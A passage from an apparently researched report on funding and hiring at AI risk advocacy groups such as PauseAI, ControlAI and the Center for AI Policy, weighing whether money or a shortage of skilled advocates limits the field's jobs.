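The timing of grants is one cause. Payment takes so long that a group that depends on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's full round should have at least eight months of money in hand when it applies. The Center for AI Policy would have needed more than $1 million, seven times what it had. PauseAI, at its survival budget, would have needed $200,000, about twice what it had, judging by its runway. Small groups find it hard to save this much, partly because donors may assume that a group with money in the bank doesn't need a grant.

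Refusals also tend to cluster, because the few people who decide on AI safety grants talk to each other. A reader of the PauseAI US appeal asked what the Survival and Flourishing Fund had said about its decision, because one funder's refusal can be evidence that others should not give either. The reader also warned that donors who rely too much on a few grantmakers' opinions could miss good opportunities. Five pending applications may therefore give an employee much less security than they appear to, because if one funder has heard something bad about the group, the other four may have heard it too.

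Fixed-term contracts pass some of the risk of a funding gap to the employee. A group with money for one year can promise only one year of work, and a 12-month contract makes this clear from the start. But the employee may spend the last few months looking for another job, when the group most needs help with its next campaign.

An open-ended contract may be no safer than a fixed-term one. The hire who completed the Center for AI Policy's team in January 2025 learned within about four months that the money was nearly gone, which is less time than most fixed-term organizers get. An applicant would learn more about job security from the group's finances than from the contract, especially how many months of spending it has in the bank, when it will hear about its next large grant, and what share of its income comes from its largest donor.

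### Which groups publish their finances

Groups mostly publish their bank balance when they need money. The Center for AI Policy, PauseAI, its British chapter and PauseAI US all disclosed their runway in appeals to donors. A group with a generous private donor has no reason to disclose its finances and may have good reasons not to, since opponents could use the information. The detailed histories above therefore overrepresent groups in financial trouble.

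The appeals also need careful reading, because a fundraiser has to make the shortage sound urgent without making the group sound doomed. Fournes acknowledged that PauseAI tried not to worry its volunteers more than the situation warranted.

Of the four groups known to have started in 2023, only the Center for AI Policy had closed by the end of 2025. A closure rate of one in four within three years would be high, but four groups are far too few to estimate a rate. The groups people remember also lasted long enough to hire staff or attract attention, while a local project with one part-time organizer can end unreported when its grant runs out.

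## What funders and staff say limits hiring

Most advocates say there are few jobs in AI risk advocacy because the field lacks money. Others think skilled people whom donors would trust are a bigger shortage. The testimony suggests that money is the main limit on organizing and junior jobs, but there is probably a real shortage of senior lobbyists. The two problems are hard to separate because donors who doubt a group's leaders will not fund its staff.

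Almost everyone who has written about what limits hiring has something at stake. The groups were asking for money, former staff of the Center for AI Policy were explaining why it closed, and funders have past grants to defend. Outsiders also know most of the funders' reasons only second-hand, from a former center employee who spoke to people familiar with them.

### The case that money is the limit

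The former employee wrote in 2025 that only a few funders refuse to fund any advocacy, but many hold it to a much higher standard than research. When he began his essay, he believed that funders broadly opposed advocacy, but these conversations changed his mind.

He blamed the high bar partly on who works for the funders. He wrote that the major ones employ four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts, and probably favor the kind of work they know. But the funders could also have hired more researchers because they already funded mainly research and needed people who could judge it.

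He also complained that funders prefer groups with immediate, concrete results. A research institute can show a finished paper, while a lobbyist may spend two years building relationships that matter only when a bill comes up. But Green-Lowe listed 122 blog posts, 70 newsletters, 46 pieces of media coverage, 16 podcast episodes and 14 research papers from his own employer, in addition to its meetings and events, and several large funders still gave nothing. If they wanted concrete results, they must have wanted something closer to a change in the law. The former employee conceded that nobody really knows what effect the center had, which is a legitimate reason for a funder to hesitate.

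Some funders' invitations also seem to be aimed at people other than advocates. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals that closed in October 2026, offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. It invited "researchers, writers, builders and conveners" to apply. That list did not include lobbyists or organizers, though a convener may well do some advocacy. The foundation promised decisions within eight weeks, so a small group that qualified would not have had to wait most of a year.

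Grassroots groups describe the worst shortages. In the November 2026 roundup, Gates called them "very underfunded" compared with the rest of AI safety, whether 501(c)(3) or 501(c)(4). Gates argued that a group that is always short of money can develop a "scarcity mindset" and stop attempting ambitious projects it could carry out. If so, a count of vacancies understates the jobs more money would create, because some groups have stopped planning for them. Gates also wrote that few people realize how little support grassroots groups have. Some donors may therefore assume someone else is paying.

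Gates wanted money to reach these groups within weeks rather than months, since there may be little time left to slow AI down. Gates also acknowledged that grassroots groups need time to turn money into results. Both are reasons to start paying organizers early, but a group that hires in a rush may repeat the Center for AI Policy's mistakes.

The groups wrote most of the roundup's summaries themselves, and nobody independently verified them. Gates also used to work full-time in grassroots advocacy. The roundup is therefore good evidence of what the groups want, but less so of what they need.

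In its 2026 appeal for funds, PauseAI said that volunteers were arriving faster than the international organization could take them in, although some chapters still had room. PauseAI had an obvious reason to say this, but the claim is believable because roughly 200 people apply to volunteer each month. Welcoming and training that many people soon becomes too much for those with other jobs.

### Why funders are cautious

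A bad lobbying campaign can leave things worse than before, while a weak research project usually only wastes money. A funder could therefore think advocacy is valuable on average and still examine each group more closely. The former employee accepted this but thought many funders were acting as if the most powerful AI were still decades away. If it might arrive within five years, waiting for more research is also risky.

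One fear is that advocates will make AI safety partisan, so that one party opposes it because the other supports it. The former employee replied that AI was entering politics anyway, and that careful advocates might make the division milder. His center had tried to do this by building relationships with both parties. AI did enter politics in the 2026 elections, as he had predicted. The elections also showed that some donors will accept political risk. Hashim and Irwin described the super PACs that support AI safety as a major funding force. But none of this shows that a given group would make the division milder.

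The forum user garrison (2026) goes further in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, arguing that partisan support does little harm to a popular cause. In garrison's view, a politician who takes up a popular issue becomes more popular without making the issue less so. For example, when Senator Bernie Sanders opposed Flock cameras, which police use to track cars, many people on the right said they disliked Sanders but agreed with him. Another example is President Trump, who backed down on tariffs under intense partisan criticism because the tariffs were unpopular. The post recommends funding groups on the right as well, and predicts that few groups will refuse money because the donor also funds the other side.

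These are a few chosen cases, and climate change is an obvious counterexample. Many measures against it have had majority support in the United States for years, yet the parties remain far apart. The argument also works better for regulating AI companies, which is popular, than for a treaty to ban superintelligence, which most voters have probably never considered. An organizer hired to recruit conservatives is less risky for a nervous funder than one who works only on the left.

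Funders also fear that advocates will get bad rules passed into law that are then hard to remove. On average, Congress repeals a law in full less than once per two-year term. Green-Lowe cited this as a reason to lobby Congress rather than the president, because a safety law would last. The former employee suggested that a bill could expire automatically or require Congress to renew it, and asked critics to say which provisions of the existing proposals worried them. An expiry date would help more with a law that is too strict than with one that is too weak, because after passing a weak law, lawmakers may feel that they have dealt with the problem and move on.

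The third concern is that if a congressional aide gives half an hour to a clumsy advocate, a better one may not get a meeting. The center's director once estimated that an average aide has only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. But the center met quarterly with most of the aides who handle AI, for a total of about two hours a year per aide. These aides presumably had more time for AI to begin with, but a persistent group can probably also increase the time they give it. The former employee mentioned Representative Bill Foster, who visited the center's demonstration day and later went to other groups' events on AI safety. This is weak evidence, since Foster is only one congressman and may have been interested already.

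In a discussion among readers of PauseAI's appeal, one passed on a further concern from a group chat, that more skilled politicians or companies could take over the political power a mass movement creates. AI companies might, for example, set up an industry body to decide which research is safe, then use it to shut out competitors while continuing their own research. The reader compared this to the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the US government created to restrain the railroads but which the railroads may have used to limit competition. The reader still supported a movement to stop the most advanced AI.

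PauseAI replied that its demand is clear, so people can more easily notice if someone changes it, and that it can stop a chapter from using its name. It also said it needed money to hire more people with political skill. Donors may hold back because they doubt its staff are good enough, but without their money it cannot hire better staff.

Another reader thought PauseAI's strategy was close to the best available but had not donated, mainly because the group does not work in the United States or China, where companies develop the most advanced AI.

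### The case that skilled people are the limit

The former employee's essay also gives the best-known version of the other explanation. He reported that other people thought the real shortage was of skilled advocates whom funders could trust. He wrote that most advocates in AI safety had at least ten years of experience, and that no fellowship trained people to go straight into advocacy. More than ten programs trained hundreds of researchers in total.

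His claim about experience fits the lobbyists in Washington, but it fits ControlAI and PauseAI much less well, since neither requires a political career. Even the lobbyists' experience doesn't prove a shortage, because a group that can pay for only two lobbyists will choose experienced ones whether or not good beginners applied.

The Center for AI Policy's history suggests that the limit on hiring can change quickly. In 2024 it found money far more easily than suitable staff, but a year later it had a full team and no money. Even in 2024, low pay was probably part of the reason suitable staff were hard to find.

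The clearest complaints about unfilled jobs come from neighboring fields. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, had 35 staff in the summer of 2026 and offered up to $503,000 a year. According to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), METR's founder, Beth Barnes, told *Business Insider* that it could raise the money it needed and wanted to be many times larger, but could not find enough people. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports a similar shortage at the organizations that some lawmakers want to audit AI companies. A proposal in Massachusetts would require far more auditors than are available, and training them may take longer than many people realize.

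These shortages are weak evidence about hiring at advocacy organizations. METR needs people who understand advanced AI systems in detail, and AI companies compete for them with very high salaries. ControlAI tells applicants that they don't need a technical background. PauseAI had to close its community manager vacancy because too many people applied, although that doesn't show how many of them could do the job well.

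An advocacy group can also recruit from other movements and from politics, as Humans in Control did when it chose a climate campaigner as director. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a broader base may be the only way for the movement to achieve its goals. A broader base would also give employers more people to hire, such as union organizers and local party staff with no background in AI research.

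### Training and junior jobs since 2025

Newcomers have more ways in than the former employee described, but few are fellowships for advocates. One new program, the Longitude DC Intensive, helps technical people move into policy. It appears in cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a personal website's list of programs that accept outsiders and either pay them or charge nothing. Policy jobs can be in government or at think tanks as well as at lobbying groups, so only some participants may become advocates.

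Most of these programs open applications briefly, once or twice a year, so someone who misses the date may have to wait six months or a year. By October 2026, many had already closed applications for the winter. The list focuses on research and leaves out ordinary jobs, so it doesn't cover every way into advocacy.

Junior jobs, such as ControlAI's policy advisor posts and the Future of Life Institute's communications associate, may matter more than courses because they pay a full salary, which most people need more. These jobs exist because both employers have money, so they also support the first explanation.

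Volunteers get some training too. At PauseAI's first training conference, in 2025, dozens of them learned about organizing, advocacy and the technical side of AI governance, handed out flyers and held a protest. One Australian volunteer spent about six hours writing a first email to a politician, then had a discouraging meeting with an aide who said AI was not the politician's responsibility. The Australian chapter now shares sample emails, compares the replies, and can send an experienced volunteer along to a first meeting. People can evidently learn the basics of lobbying fairly quickly, but learning to negotiate the text of a bill takes much longer.

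The field lost both an employer and an entry route when the Center for AI Policy ran out of money. The center brought 14 university teams to Congress in February 2025 to demonstrate AI risks, and its network grew to 25 colleges. Green-Lowe had planned to bring hundreds of volunteers to Washington that fall. A funding shortage like this can leave fewer trained people to hire a few years later.

The former employee wanted someone to start an organization that trains and places advocates. His models were Talos, which prepares people for policy careers in Europe, and Tarbell, which prepares them for journalism. Open Philanthropy seemed willing to consider applications for such a project.

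### What would tell the two explanations apart

The most useful evidence would be how long vacancies last at groups with plenty of money. ControlAI expects to fill a post in Washington in four to six weeks. If it stayed open for six months while the money was available, the likely reason would be a shortage of suitable people. An outsider would have to check that ControlAI had not kept one advertisement online to hire several people.

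The number of applicants would help decide between the two explanations only if employers also said how many they would have been happy to hire. If 98 of 100 applicants for one job are unsuitable, either explanation could still be right.

Salaries provide some evidence of what limits hiring, because employers that have money but cannot find people usually raise pay. Encode will exceed its advertised maximum for former chiefs of staff in Congress, which suggests that such people are scarce. PauseAI's low salaries suggest the opposite for organizers, because a group that could afford more and was struggling to hire would probably offer more.

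PauseAI's 2026 grant is a small test of whether money or a shortage of suitable people limits its hiring, because PauseAI had already said which posts it would fill with more money. If it fills those posts within a few months of receiving the grant, money was the main obstacle. If they are still empty a year later and PauseAI still has the money, a shortage of suitable people will look much more likely.

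Even if people who own shares in AI companies start to give on the scale that Stan described, groups may be slow to hire because the money could disappear again. Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, asked people who know AI safety funding how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80 percent of their value within two years. One of them passed on an estimate of 10 percent from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher (*Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, 2026). Given that risk, a sensible director might leave a post empty even with a good candidate and the money to hire them.
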